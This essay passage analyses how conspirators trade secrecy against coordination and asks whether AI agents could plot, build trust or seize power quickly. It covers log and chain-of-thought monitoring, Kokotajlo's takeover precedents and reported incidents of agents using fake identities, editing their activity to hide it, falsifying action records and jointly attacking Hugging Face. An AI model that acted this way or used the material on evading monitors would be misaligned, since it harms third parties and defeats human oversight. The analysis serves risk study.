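Plotters can reduce the risk of exposure by talking less and knowing less about one another, but that makes it harder to work together. Researchers call this the trade-off between secrecy and efficiency.

In an example from Baccara and Bar-Isaac, a group member becomes more reliable if he lets another member hold incriminating information about him, because the other can then punish him for cheating. But if the police catch the person holding the information, they catch both. Suppose each such tie gains the group 1 and each arrest loses it 2. Ann and Bob each have a one in four chance of being caught on their own. If Bob holds information about Ann, the tie causes an extra arrest only when the police catch Bob and would otherwise have missed Ann. The chance of that is 1/4 × 3/4, or 3/16, so the expected loss from the tie is 3/8. That is less than the gain of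 1, so the tie is worth having.

Two riskier members now join, each with a chance β of being caught. If β is at most 7/16, the group does best as two separate pairs, which is a very small cell structure. If β is higher, the newcomers should entrust their information to Ann or Bob, who are less likely to be caught. The best structure therefore depends on how evenly the police spread their attention. If the police look for activity instead, it can be best for one person to hold everyone's information and take no part in the crimes.

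Crossley, Edwards and colleagues (2012), in *Covert social movement networks and the secrecy-efficiency trade off*, looked for these effects among the British suffragettes. Until 1912 suffragettes who broke the law usually wanted to be arrested, because trials brought publicity. In 1913 and 1914 they turned to a sustained campaign of arson and bombing and tried to avoid arrest. A Home Office file lists 1,992 court appearances by 1,214 people. The researchers treated two people as connected if they had appeared in court together.

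In the four earlier phases of the campaign, the average defendant was connected to between 40 and 92 others, depending on the phase, but in the secret phase she was connected to only nine. The largest connected group shrank from at least 91 percent of the defendants in every earlier phase to 52 percent. A message between two connected women would have had to pass through more people. The suffragettes were still open to newcomers, however, since 77 percent of the defendants in the final phase had not appeared in court before.

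The figures cover only people the police caught, and show whom they were tried with but not whom else they knew. Women trying to escape may have ended up in court alone after acting in a group, which would make the network look more scattered than it was. The movement's leaders had also expelled some of its main organisers, so it may have broken up partly because nobody was coordinating it.

A group with a complicated task may not be able to scatter like this. The sociologists Wayne Baker and Robert Faulkner studied three price-fixing conspiracies among American makers of heavy electrical equipment in the 1950s. According to OpenScienceASAP's *Review of “The Social Organization of Conspiracy”*, firms that fixed the prices of switchgear and transformers made fairly routine decisions and organised themselves loosely. Fixing turbine prices required much more information, and that conspiracy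 was the most centralised. Baker and Faulkner argued that senior executives had to meet face to face to make complex decisions in secret.

Participants in the turbine conspiracy were also less likely to be found guilty, although the top executives among them ran a higher risk. Because these verdicts came after the authorities had found the conspiracies, they do not show which structure would have stayed secret longest.

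Eilstrup-Sangiovanni and Jones argue that scattered networks are weaker than their reputation suggests. Their members have no courts or recognised leader to settle disputes, so they depend on personal trust, which is easier to maintain in a small group of similar people. Networks that try to grow by joining with others often split. Decentralised groups also find it hard to enforce security rules. In Italy in the 1970s, some left-wing militant organisations let local leaders recruit whole groups without waiting for background checks, and the state infiltrated them heavily.

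Poor communication can ruin a plot even if nobody leaks it. In October 1970 one cell of the Quebec Liberation Front kidnapped a British diplomat, and another, apparently without knowing the plan, kidnapped a Quebec minister. The first cell announced that both men would go free if the government met two demands, while the second insisted that the government meet all the group's demands. The minister was killed and the movement lost its popular support. The militants who killed President Sadat of Egypt in 1981 told many of their own local leaders only at the last moment, partly to prevent leaks. Those leaders were unprepared for the wave of arrests that followed, and the government crushed the uprising within days.

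Eilstrup-Sangiovanni and Jones chose well-known networks, not a representative sample, so their cases cannot show how often secret groups fail. But the cases show why the thousand people in the earlier example could hardly carry out a coup in ten days just by hurrying. To coordinate at that speed, they would have to communicate constantly, which is one of the things most likely to expose them.

### Would AI agents keep a secret better?

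Replacing people with AI agents would greatly reduce the number who might talk. At the highest estimate of each person's yearly chance of leaking, a secret shared by four people has about a 1 percent chance of being exposed within ten years, compared with 89 percent for one shared by a thousand. If agents did the other 996 people's work without leaking anything, the plot would be fairly safe from exposure even if the agents didn't speed it up.

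But the agents would still have to carry out the plot, and their actions might expose it. If they had to send the same million messages, each could have at most about a 1 in 100 million chance of exposing the plot to keep the total risk at 1 percent. That chance is over 200 times lower than it was for the people in the earlier example. The agents may also need more messages than people would, given how much effort Zarov and colleagues' agents spent on coordination. Outsiders may notice the results too, as Hugging Face did when OpenAI's agents attacked it in July 2026.

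People can talk in a park and leave no record, but companies often log what their AI agents write and which tools they use, so that engineers can find faults. Imagine that a plot uses 300 agents, each producing one transcript a day, in a company whose agents produce a million a day in total. If an overseer reads a random 1,000 of these every day, the chance that the sample includes at least one of the plot's transcripts is about 26 percent on any given day and about 95 percent over ten days. If the overseer recognises only one in ten of the plot's transcripts as suspicious, the ten-day chance of detection is about 26 percent. Producing the same number of transcripts in fewer days would not help the plotters if the overseer kept reading the same share, because each transcript would be just as likely to be read.

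Stored logs add another risk, and this one does grow with time. Someone may search old records after a new suspicion arises, or with a better AI monitor than the one that first read them. If a plot's messages are sent evenly over ten years, they sit in storage for an average of five years before the plot ends, compared with five days if they are sent evenly over ten days. Plotters whose messages are logged therefore have a reason to hurry.

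Many models also write out their reasoning before they act. OpenAI's *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior* (2025) found that an AI monitor caught far more cheating on coding tasks when it could read this reasoning than when it saw only the model's actions. It also found that penalising a model for suspicious reasoning could lead the model to hide its intentions and keep cheating.

Written reasoning can be incomplete even without such penalties. In Anthropic's *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), researchers put hints about the answer into questions. When a hint changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in only 25 percent of cases and DeepSeek's R1 in 39 percent. A long, complicated plan might be harder for a model to leave out of its reasoning than a single hint, but an overseer who finds nothing suspicious in the reasoning still can't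 be sure that nothing is wrong.

Investigators who have the weights and the logs can also restart a copy of the AI from the point just before a suspicious act, change one detail and see whether it does the same thing again. They can't do this with a human suspect. A replay may not match the original exactly, since the outside world will have changed and models' outputs are usually partly random. But with enough repetitions, investigators could tell whether the AI tends to act that way or did so by chance.

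Dividing into cells protects AI agents that share the same weights less than it protects human plotters. Two agents with separate contexts may know nothing of each other's work, so investigators who capture one transcript may learn only one part of the plan. But if they show that the weights contain a secret loyalty, they expose every copy at once.

### AI agents as informers

An agent might also report the plot deliberately. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4, published in May 2025, describes tests in which the model had access to a command line, instructions to act boldly and evidence of serious wrongdoing by its users. It often took drastic action, such as locking users out of systems or emailing journalists and the police. Anthropic warned that the model might do this by mistake if its information was misleading.

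Other findings give less reason to hope that AI will inform on plotters. Zarov and colleagues' agents almost stopped reporting concerns as training went on, and some models in the Berkeley research protected one another from shutdown. Whether a model reports wrongdoing evidently depends on its training, its instructions and who it would be reporting.

Because copies share these dispositions, Grimes's assumption that leaks are independent fails for them. Suppose a plotter is 95 percent sure that his model will never report him. Suppose also that, if he is wrong, each copy will report him once every ten years on average. With a thousand copies, his chance of exposure over ten years is about 5 percent, much lower than with a thousand people. Over ten days, however, it is still about 4.7 percent, compared with 0.6 percent for a thousand people, because if the copies are willing to report him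 at all, one of them will probably do so within days. Acting quickly would therefore protect this plotter very little, and he would do better to spend the time testing his model.

A chief executive who controls training could try to remove the model's tendency to report, but that training would also leave records. A head of state who buys a model from a company may not be able to change it. Either might be able to restrict access to the logs, which is the main advantage a powerful person would have over an AI acting alone. Such an AI would normally run on computers whose owners keep the logs and may use other AI systems to read them. Unless it had escaped to unmonitored hardware, it would have to do most of its early work where the people it was trying to deceive could monitor it.

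A report also has to reach someone who is willing and able to act on it. Whitehurst's superiors had his letters for years and did nothing. If an agent can report only to the company that runs it, and the chief executive is the plotter, its report may warn only him.

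## How fast could an AI win the trust of the people it still needs?

A plotter who has replaced his fellow conspirators with AI agents still has to deal with outsiders, whom he can't copy as he can the agents. A power company has to keep supplying his data centre, officials have to process his permits, and voters or soldiers have to tolerate the result. These people only have to decide that dealing with him, or with his AI, is safe enough. Unlike the recruits Nasser vetted, they don't have to know about the plot or share its aims.

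The trust someone needs before cooperating depends on the stakes, as it does for officers deciding whether to join a coup. If an honest partner would bring a gain of G and a cheat a loss of L, cooperating is worthwhile only if the chance that the partner is honest is above L/(G + L). A supplier who could gain or lose the same amount needs a chance of just over 50 percent, and one who is paid in advance barely needs to trust the buyer. An official who would gain 1 from doing a favour, but lose 99 if it sent him to prison, has to be more than 99 percent sure that his partner is honest.

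### Why a good record takes time

Suppose the official starts at even odds that a new partner is honest. Honest partners always behave well in this example, and dishonest ones behave well 90 percent of the time, since cheating over small things is rarely worthwhile. Each good encounter multiplies the odds of honesty by 1/0.9, or about 1.11. Ten good encounters bring the official to 74 percent confidence. Reaching 99 percent, or odds of 99 to 1, takes 44 good encounters, the smallest n for which (1/0.9)^n exceeds 99. That takes three years and eight months with one encounter a month, or about six weeks with one a day.

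An AI could win trust sooner by dealing with people more often, or with many people at once. If a thousand copies each served a different customer and the customers shared their experiences, there might be 44 good reports within a morning. But some promises take months to test, however fast the AI thinks. If it makes 44 promises today that fall due in six months, nobody can check before then whether it kept them.

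Harder tests also build trust faster. If a temptation is so large that a dishonest partner would resist it only half the time, seven passes are enough, because such a partner would pass all seven only one time in 128. But an official who tempts a stranger with something valuable may lose it, so people tend to begin with small tests, from which they learn little.

A deceiver who behaves perfectly until the prize is worth taking will pass any number of tests. Suppose the official thinks there is a 50 percent chance that his partner is honest, a 45 percent chance that he is an ordinary cheat and a 5 percent chance that he is a patient deceiver of this kind. Repeated good encounters can rule out the ordinary cheat, but the official's confidence that his partner is honest cannot rise above 50/55, or about 91 percent. AI may also make good behaviour less informative, because an AI agent can easily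 do dull, honest work for years. If dishonest partners behaved well 99 percent of the time, the official in the first example would need 458 good encounters instead of 44.

### Earning a maintainer's trust, and demanding it

Between 2021 and 2024, someone using the name Jia Tan patiently deceived a partner, Lasse Collin. The target was XZ Utils, a free file-compression program that many versions of the Linux operating system include. Collin had designed its file format with others in the 2000s and maintained the program as an unpaid hobby.

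Russ Cox's *Timeline of the xz open source attack* (2024) begins in October 2021, when Tan sent the project a small, harmless patch. More good patches followed. From April 2022, "Jigar Kumar" and "Dennis Ens" wrote to the project's mailing list to complain about slow progress and call for a new maintainer. Collin, the maintainer, answered that long-term mental health problems limited what he could do. By the end of June he was calling Tan practically a co-maintainer. Cox thinks "Kumar" and "Ens" were probably fake identities, created to push Collin into giving Tan more control.

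By 30 December 2022, Tan could change the program directly, without anyone's approval (The Intercept, 2024). In February 2024, almost 28 months after the first patch, Tan hid a backdoor in some test files. It would have let the attacker run any command on an affected machine without logging in. Andres Freund, a software engineer, discovered the backdoor about five weeks later. By then it had reached test versions of two major Linux systems, Debian and Fedora. Nobody has publicly established who Tan was.

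An AI could have written Tan's patches in days, but that would not have saved two years, because a maintainer who receives two years' worth of patches in a weekend has more to review and no added reason to trust the sender. Winning trust took only part of the 28 months. Tan had direct access for the second half, and some of the changes in 2023 prepared for the backdoor. Another developer then proposed changing a different program in a way that would have defeated the attack, and one security researcher has speculated that this made Tan hurry.

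In July 2026 an AI agent tried to get malicious code into another open-source project within days. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI, was running a hacking exercise in which agents had to break into a simulated network. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) covers 122 runs with seven models. AISI had given the agents internet access and switched off the developers' filters against misuse. In ten of the runs, agents took 19 unauthorised actions on the live internet, 17 of them by Anthropic's Mythos 5.

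In the most serious case, a Mythos 5 agent tried to solve the exercise by slipping malicious code into a real project. It researched the project's maintainers, invented several identities and used them to press one maintainer to approve the code. The maintainer refused. When challenged publicly, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless and considered starting again under a new name. It also tried to get people to run files it sent them. One recipient became suspicious and opened the code only in an isolated environment. The activity lasted from 25 to 28 July, when AISI's security team noticed unusual traffic and shut down the runs within an hour.

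Both Tan and the agent seem to have used invented supporters. Tan's spoke up for someone who had been sending useful patches for six months, while the agent's had no such record to cite. We would expect this refusal from the trust calculation, but it is only one refusal. AISI says that in several cases the margin between failure and success was narrow and depended on people's vigilance. An exhausted maintainer like Collin might have given in.

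The tests also provide little evidence of how patient an AI could be. The agent had a task to finish, and in some runs faulty instructions had led it to believe that no permitted solution existed. AISI's technical paper, quoted by the programmer Simon Willison, says it is uncertain how far the model recognised that it was dealing with real people. Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist interviewed for Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again*, thinks the more immediate danger comes from people who deliberately give capable agents the tools to do harm. Such a person could tell an agent to write good patches for two years before doing anything harmful. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the AI safety group Apollo Research, worries more that agents keep choosing approaches nobody authorised. An agent that chose Tan's approach on its own would have to keep one aim for longer than many models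 stay in use.

An AI could also try many projects at once. If each two-year campaign had an independent 5 percent chance of success, a hundred of them would have a better than 99 percent chance of at least one success. But they would still take two years, and each would leave evidence. The discovery of one would probably lead other maintainers to re-examine the strangers who had been helping them.

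### Allies who share an enemy

People sometimes join forces with a stranger within weeks. Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in April 1519 with about 500 men. Eyewitness accounts cited on Oxford University Press's blog (2021) put his arrival in Tlaxcala, a state hostile to the Aztecs, in early September. The Tlaxcalans first fought the Spaniards, then joined them. A Macmillan textbook chapter, *Spanish Conquest of the Aztec and Inca Empires*, puts a combined Spanish and Tlaxcalan force in the field by October.

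The Tlaxcalans had little evidence that Cortés was honest, and the Spaniards did later break their treaties with their allies. But the Aztecs made war on their neighbours for captives and labourers, and took tribute from those they conquered, so defeating them was worth a considerable risk. If an ally would gain three times as much from victory as it would lose from betrayal, joining is worthwhile when the stranger is more than 25 percent likely to be honest. A common enemy therefore speeds up an alliance by reducing how much trust it requires.

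In *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as precedents for takeover* (2020), the AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo argues that such conquests make an AI takeover more plausible. Francisco Pizarro entered the Inca empire in 1532 with 168 soldiers, took the emperor hostage and ruled through him. In 1506, Afonso de Albuquerque helped the king of Portugal plan the capture of strategic ports around the Indian Ocean. He had carried out the plan by 1513, usually with about a thousand men and sometimes against enemies with more cannon.

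Better weapons helped all three, but Kokotajlo doubts they were enough. He thinks that if Cortés had given his equipment to 500 local warriors, trained them and left, they would probably not have conquered Mexico. He suggests that the Europeans were also better at strategy and diplomacy, because they had done this kind of thing before and their opponents had not. The Portuguese had been taking ports around Africa for more than a century, and Pizarro could copy Cortés. If so, an AI would need only a similar advantage over people, not miraculous technology. Kokotajlo imagines it advising one human faction against another until it became the real ruler.

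Many readers objected that disease was the main cause of these conquests. Macmillan's *Making Historical Arguments* rates European viruses at least as significant as military technology in Cortés's victory, since smallpox killed thousands of people and left many others too sick to fight. Kokotajlo replied that smallpox reached the Aztec capital only after Cortés had held the emperor hostage there and fled, that it also struck Cortés's allies, and that Afonso had no epidemic to help him. For a while he limited his claim to times of chaos and disruption, but he withdrew the caveat after reading three histories of the period.

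His reply is convincing about the alliance, because the Tlaxcalans were marching with Cortés months before the epidemic, but less so about the victory, since the final siege came after smallpox had spread through the region. In Peru, an epidemic arrived before Pizarro and helped start the civil war he exploited.

Support from home is another difficulty. Kokotajlo says the conquests were more or less complete without it, but acknowledges that Afonso received reinforcements. Cortés, whose expedition was illegal, defeated a Spanish force twice the size of his own that had come to arrest him, then added the survivors to his army. Kokotajlo also grants that claiming to represent a powerful state may have been crucial in getting Cortés and Pizarro an audience. A president who uses AI can truthfully make the same claim. An AI acting alone represents no state, although Kokotajlo has suggested that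 it might warn people that every later AI would offer the same terms.

Oxford University Press calls the story of a small, heroic group of Spaniards a myth. Kokotajlo's figures for the last assault on the Aztec capital, in May 1521, are about 1,000 Spaniards and between 80,000 and 200,000 native allies. The Spaniards made up around 1 percent of the army, so the war looks as much like a rebellion that the Spaniards later took over as like a conquest by 500 men. Kokotajlo can accept most of this, because he thinks diplomacy decided the outcome. But it means that a stranger who wants to repeat the feat has to find a large army already looking for help.

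He also denies that he picked a few successes from among many failures. But some expeditions failed badly. Pánfilo de Narváez, whom Cortés had defeated, led about 300 men into Florida in 1528, and only four came back.

Even the successful conquests took years. Cortés needed two years to capture the Aztec capital, and Kokotajlo dates complete Spanish dominance of Peru to 1572, forty years after Pizarro arrived.

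### What the persuasion experiments measured

Cortés could negotiate with only a few leaders at a time, but an AI can talk to a great many people at once. Recent experiments show AI is also good at changing people's minds. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner et al., 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. Several of the researchers work at AISI.

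In the first three experiments, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100. They then exchanged text messages with a human or an AI persuader, without being told which, for a median of 14 minutes and rated the proposal again. For comparison, the researchers measured how much ratings changed after a chat with an AI about a non-political topic.

The human persuaders had good reason to try hard. The debaters, who included four world champions, chose the proposals they expected to argue best, spent about eight paid hours researching them and competed for a top prize of £1,000. Most of them later returned for about eight hours of coaching, in which they could practise against the AI and see what it would have written in their place. The canvassers came from a British fundraising firm and had typically held about 10,000 such conversations each.

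| Human persuaders | Change in agreement, in points | AI's lead over them, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary people recruited online | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The AI systems moved people by about 13 points on average. Of those who initially opposed a proposal, 48 percent supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24 to 34 percent after talking to a human, depending on the group.

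Much of this advantage came from speed. The AI systems answered in under a second with an average of 294 words, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When Hackenburg and colleagues held the AI systems to human speed and length, the systems did no better than the coached debaters and made only about 12 checkable claims per conversation, down from about 37.

False claims persuaded people about as well as true ones. How strongly participants felt that their partner had lied was almost unrelated to the share of the partner's claims that were false (a correlation of 0.05). Talking with a partner therefore gave participants very little information about the partner's honesty, which is what the official in the trust calculation most needs to know.

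In the fourth experiment, participants could give any part of a real £1 bonus to Save the Children. Talking to an AI raised the average gift by about 21 pence compared with a chat about something else, and talking to a professional canvasser raised it by about 7 pence.

These effects mostly wore off. In September 2026 the researchers asked participants in the first three experiments for their opinions again, five to ten months after the conversations. Among those who answered, the AI systems' effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was too small to distinguish from zero. The effect on donations was no longer detectable after about four and a half months.

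A short conversation could still matter if the decision follows soon, such as when a voter goes to the polls the next morning or an official is deciding whether to sign a form. It might also help during a seizure of power, when a plotter needs crowds to stay at home for a few days. It would be much less useful to someone who needs a general's support for a year. Repeated conversations might sustain the effect, but Hackenburg and colleagues did not test this.

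The participants in these experiments also took no serious risk. They had volunteered for paid surveys, and the most they could give away was a pound. Their partners were strangers, and Hackenburg and colleagues say that AI may not outperform persuaders whom people already know and trust. An officer who reads an AI's argument for joining a coup can call a friend before acting. The AI also has to get its message past any checks on his messaging systems and keep him reading, and few people outside a paid study will spend 15 minutes discussing policy with a stranger.

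### Do systems already in wide use start with trust?

An AI that people already use may start with some of their trust. Hackenburg and colleagues note that hundreds of millions of people talk to general-purpose chatbots every week. If the official in the trust calculation begins 90 percent confident, he needs only 23 good encounters to reach 99 percent, instead of 44. Someone who has relied on the same assistant every day for a year has already had far more good encounters than that.

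Most of those encounters, however, were easy tests of whether the AI could be trusted. An assistant that corrects spreadsheets has little to gain by doing it badly, so a thousand good spreadsheets are weak evidence of how it would behave if it controlled a payment system. Frequent use doesn't prove that people trust the assistant either, since they also use tools whose answers they check.

A system can inherit a reputation it did nothing to earn. Linux users trusted XZ Utils because of Collin's long record, and Tan benefited from that record by becoming a maintainer. When an AI company releases new weights under a familiar name, the new model similarly benefits from its predecessors' good behaviour. A chief executive who planted a secret loyalty in the new model would not have to wait for the public to trust it, and customers might adopt the update on the day it came out.

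The company that builds a trusted system also has some power over what its users hear. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that even if rival campaigns have equal access to the best AI persuaders, the developers can decide which positions their models will argue for. An assistant that people have used for years might persuade them more, or for longer, than the anonymous partners in the experiments did, but the experiments did not measure this.

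Trust of this kind is easier to lose than to build. Suppose honest partners also fail 1 percent of the time. A single failure lowers the official's confidence from 99 percent to about 91 percent, and restoring it takes 25 more good encounters. If one copy of a model betrays a user, people who know that other copies share its weights have reason to distrust all of them.

An AI acting alone could use its developer's reputation only while it worked inside the developer's products, where the developer can usually read its logs. If it escaped to other hardware, it would have to earn trust under a new name or impersonate someone people already trust. A head of state needs less trust, because many officials will carry out orders that look lawful even if they distrust the person giving them.

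## What have large groups of AI agents done so far?

In July 2026, about 700 AI agents took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI was testing the agents' hacking skills, and nobody had told them to work together or to access Hugging Face. Ten months earlier, by Anthropic's account, hackers working for the Chinese state had directed AI agents against about thirty organisations. Neither group of agents was trying to seize power, but both cases show how agents can behave outside the small games and exercises in which researchers usually study them.

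### The attack on Hugging Face

In the test, ExploitGym, an agent has to use a known weakness in a program to obtain a "flag", a piece of data that proves it broke in. Some tasks are impossible because the weakness doesn't lead to the flag. According to OpenAI, 198 of the 898 tasks have never been solved by any model. The company launched tens of thousands of agents with its usual misuse filters switched off. It meant to isolate each agent from the internet and from the other agents.

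Agents with impossible tasks looked for ways to cheat. They noticed that they shared a store of software packages and began leaving messages for one another there. Within hours they had worked out how to calculate the flag for any task. But they had read a paper describing the test and concluded that an automated scorer would check their records and fail any agent that hadn't used the intended weakness. OpenAI's version had no such check, so they could have passed by submitting the flag. Instead they spent days trying to fool the check they expected, and hundreds of them attacked Hugging Face, largely to learn how the scorer worked. Along the way they got past technical barriers at both OpenAI and Hugging Face.

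This account of the motive comes from *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), which Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt carried out for METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety group. The main dates are below, mostly from OpenAI's own report.

| Date in 2026 (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 12 May | An agent in training leaves the earliest message to other agents that OpenAI has found |
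| 27 June | A security alert leads staff to agents misusing the package store, and they advise that the test need not stop |
| 5–7 July | OpenAI takes the store offline, rebuilds it and resumes testing |
| 8 July | Agents reach the internet and start new message boards |
| 10 July | An agent shares working Hugging Face logins with the others |
| 11 July | Agents extract data from Hugging Face's internal systems at 04:38 and run their first command there at 16:07 |
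| 12 July | Many of the agents stop running at about 01:30, for unknown reasons |
| 13 July | Hugging Face locks out the rest |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses a security incident |
| 20 July | OpenAI finds evidence that its own agents were responsible |
| 21 July | OpenAI makes this public |

Once the agents could run commands on one part of Hugging Face's production system, they gained administrative access to several of its computer clusters in less than 13 hours. They also downloaded four private code repositories. Thomas Wolf, one of Hugging Face's founders, said they stole no critical data, according to ETN's *Hugging Face joutui torjumaan tekoälyhyökkäystä avoimella kielimallilla*. OpenAI's list of what they took includes logins for Hugging Face's production databases and internal messaging, so whether Wolf is right depends on what counts as critical.

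### Joining without recruitment

An agent posted the first message on the main board at about 23:00 on 8 July. Three hours later, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. The number of agents posting had doubled about every half hour, while the Free Officers' membership doubled about every six months. By the end of 13 July, roughly 1,200 agents had taken part and sent more than 70,000 messages and files.

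The early pace didn't last. Only 23 more agents posted in the next three hours, and many of the later ones arrived when OpenAI launched further batches on 10 and 11 July. The board could grow only as fast as OpenAI launched agents that could find it.

Nobody had to persuade these agents to join or check their loyalty. They found the board while looking for something else, and many began posting immediately. About 95 percent of them ran on one research model that OpenAI never meant to release, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI had trained the research model to persist with hard tasks and collaborate with other agents. When the company later reviewed that training, it found that agents had sometimes improvised channels to communicate with each other and that the training had reinforced this behavior.

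The case shows that a developer can unintentionally produce agents that cooperate in groups of hundreds. It doesn't show that every model's copies will cooperate, and in the public-goods games some models' copies kept everything for themselves.

The attack spread in much the same way. Wijk and colleagues identified 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack began, and more than 90 percent of them joined it. Only about 20 percent of the board's agents were involved until early on the morning of 11 July, when one agent showed that it could extract data from Hugging Face's servers. By that afternoon, nearly all of the board's agents were involved.

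The officers Singh studied also rushed to join a coup once they expected it to succeed, but they had far more to lose than the agents did if they were wrong. An agent with an impossible task already expected to fail at it. If an agent loses almost nothing by joining a failed attempt, even a small chance of success makes joining worthwhile.

### Dividing the work

Each agent had a fixed computing budget, and its run ended when the budget ran out. About ten hours after opening the main board, its founder met a newcomer with a much larger budget. The founder sent the newcomer its notes and let it take over the research. Most rulers take much longer to hand over power, but these two agents had been given the same task, and the founder had no reason to fear its successor.

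The newcomer sent out hundreds of assignments, about a tenth of all those on the board while it was active. Agents that received them often passed parts of the work on to others. In a random sample of 30 agents, nine had at some point received work that originated with the newcomer. Other agents also gave orders, and they did most of the coordinating once the attack on Hugging Face was under way. They assigned newcomers to "lanes", each covering one part of the job.

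Some of the research required an agent to risk its own task. For example, an agent had to crash its program, and risk losing it, to test whether it would restart in an easier version. The coordinator appointed recruiters to find agents with little budget left and persuade them to run these experiments.

One recruiter told a hesitant agent that it had no score left to lose, because it had already seen the flag improperly, and that the result would help hundreds of others. In its private reasoning, the agent noted that it was reluctant to throw away its remaining budget, then decided that fairness and the value to the group came first. Shulman had predicted that copies that cared only about their group would sacrifice themselves. These agents still gave some weight to their own scores, but they often yielded when another agent pressed them.

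The agents' rules for working together were less impressive. An agent could announce a plan and wait for vetoes, but one agent allowed only about 40 seconds for objections before going ahead. Another asked everyone to leave shared files alone, then found that somebody had changed them anyway.

Because the board admitted anyone, an agent also couldn't be sure who had written a message. On 13 July, the group's fifth day, it was still working out how to identify its members. After one agent had accidentally impersonated another, some began adding cryptographic signatures, which let a reader check that two messages came from the same sender. At least 19 agents published the keys for this, and they sent 429 signed messages that day.

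Wijk and colleagues think the agents on the board reached several milestones that no single agent of similar ability could have reached, however long it ran. One was getting information about the scorer back to the others after an agent had handed in its work and stopped running. But by 13 July the agents still had no general way to fool the scorer, and they were trying to defeat a check that didn't exist. Over a thousand agents, nearly all with the same weights, had read the same paper and wrongly concluded that the check was real.

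### Refusals and secrecy

The agents often recognised that the attack went beyond their task. One wrote that the user had authorised only the test's own server. Another acknowledged that Hugging Face was out of scope but argued that it should continue because its task was impossible and its peers were already attacking.

Wijk and colleagues describe one agent that called the activity malicious and stayed out of it, and one that refused to delete or restart Hugging Face's machines but kept using its stolen access. In another case, an agent proposed to the board that it email a researcher to ask for access to a dataset. Another agent vetoed the idea as manipulation of a real person, and the first agent obeyed. These are examples, not a full count of the agents that objected. Fewer than a tenth of the 533 established agents stayed out of the attack, and some of those may have been busy with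 other work.

None of the agents told a human. A search of about 1,300 transcripts found between three and six in which an agent considered it. Some of these agents decided that reporting wasn't their job, and others saw no way to do it and didn't look for one. Because nearly all the agents shared the same weights, their silence is much less surprising than it would be among 700 people. A plotter would still have been lucky to get that silence, since nobody had tested whether the research model would report.

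Working in parallel made the agents faster but also easier to notice. They overloaded the package store on 4 July, which is why OpenAI rebuilt it. Wolf has said that Hugging Face's security team first noticed many simultaneous attempts, some of them clumsy, and soon realised from their number and strangeness that this was not an ordinary human attack.

They had also made little effort to hide from people. Their messages were in a store belonging to OpenAI, which was testing them, and anyone at the company with access could have read them. But OpenAI did not connect its agents with the attack until 20 July, after an alert about a further break-in, this time into its own systems. Because these agents were careless, the case is little evidence of how long a careful group could stay hidden.

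In at least 96 transcripts, about 7 percent of the total, agents had falsified part of the record of their actions, so that it showed one command while the computer ran another. They were practising for the scorer, and the falsifications that investigators found were small and obvious. But a human overseer would read the same records, and a group of agents that wanted to deceive people could use the same technique.

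### Dependence on other people's computers

The agents used other people's resources without asking permission, so they didn't need anyone's trust. They worked through a computer that somebody else had rented from the cloud company Modal, and stored files in a stranger's account on another service. They also chose one stolen Hugging Face login over others partly because the account looked well established, so they were relying on its owner's reputation too.

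But the agents depended on OpenAI to keep them running. Many of them stopped at once on 12 July, including all eleven that the investigation ranked as the attack's main coordinators. Activity fell sharply even before Hugging Face shut out the rest. Because so many ordinary participants stopped at the same time, nobody can tell how much the loss of the coordinators mattered. OpenAI's staff began ending the remaining tests on 19 July and had blocked new ones by the next day, but a chief executive who wanted such a group could let it keep running.

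### How much the investigators could see

The three investigators spent six days at OpenAI. They agreed to study only events between 26 June and 13 July, and OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report. They say it acknowledged any important removals. They couldn't run the research model because OpenAI had restricted access to it.

The transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long, were more than three people could read, so Wijk and colleagues gave most of the analysis to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack. These analyst agents made errors and often adopted the point of view of the agents they were reading about. Wijk and colleagues found no deliberately misleading analysis, but they say they can't rule it out.

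To study motive, the analysts examined 100 agents that joined in the busiest hour and recorded every reason they gave. Of these agents, 97 cited information about the scorer or access to it, 89 cited solutions or other agents' transcripts, 66 cited shared infrastructure or logins, and 21 cited helping other agents. The investigators had no time to check these classifications carefully. The counts of agents and messages are more reliable because they come from the board itself, and the investigators had a nearly complete copy of it.

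### A warning or an accident?

Ajeya Cotra, one of the three, drew a much more alarming conclusion than the joint report. She wrote that, compared with the cheating researchers knew of six months earlier, the incident felt more than halfway to a full AI takeover. She expects that within another six months, agents will probably be able to keep a hidden group of copies running inside an AI company without permission. That group could then disable the systems meant to detect it and draw in newer, more capable models. Meanwhile, the company would hand more of its work to AI, and governments and armies would come to depend on the same AI systems.

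"Halfway" is Cotra's impression rather than a measurement. Most of her remaining steps also require agents to share an aim for months or years, across several generations of models, whereas these agents were trying to pass a test that would be over in days. Cotra agrees that they weren't trying hard to hide or to plan for the long term, but thinks they easily could have if human investigators had been the ones they were trying to fool. In her scenario, preparing for a takeover takes longer than days. As in Karnofsky's scenario, people would do much of the preparation themselves, for commercial reasons, while the agents hid their part.

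OpenAI describes the incident as an outlier, caused by a rare combination of impossible tasks, a very persistent model and messages that drew other agents in. In its preliminary experiments, the instructions and software from its products cut the tendency to attack outside systems by a factor of more than 100. A second AI that reviews risky actions would have caught most of the dangerous ones. These safeguards may work well against agents that misbehave without anyone intending it, but somebody who wanted agents to act this way could leave the safeguards off, as OpenAI did for the test.

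OpenAI also warns that organisations should stop assuming that "the attention and coordination limits of individual human attackers" will hold back a sophisticated operation.

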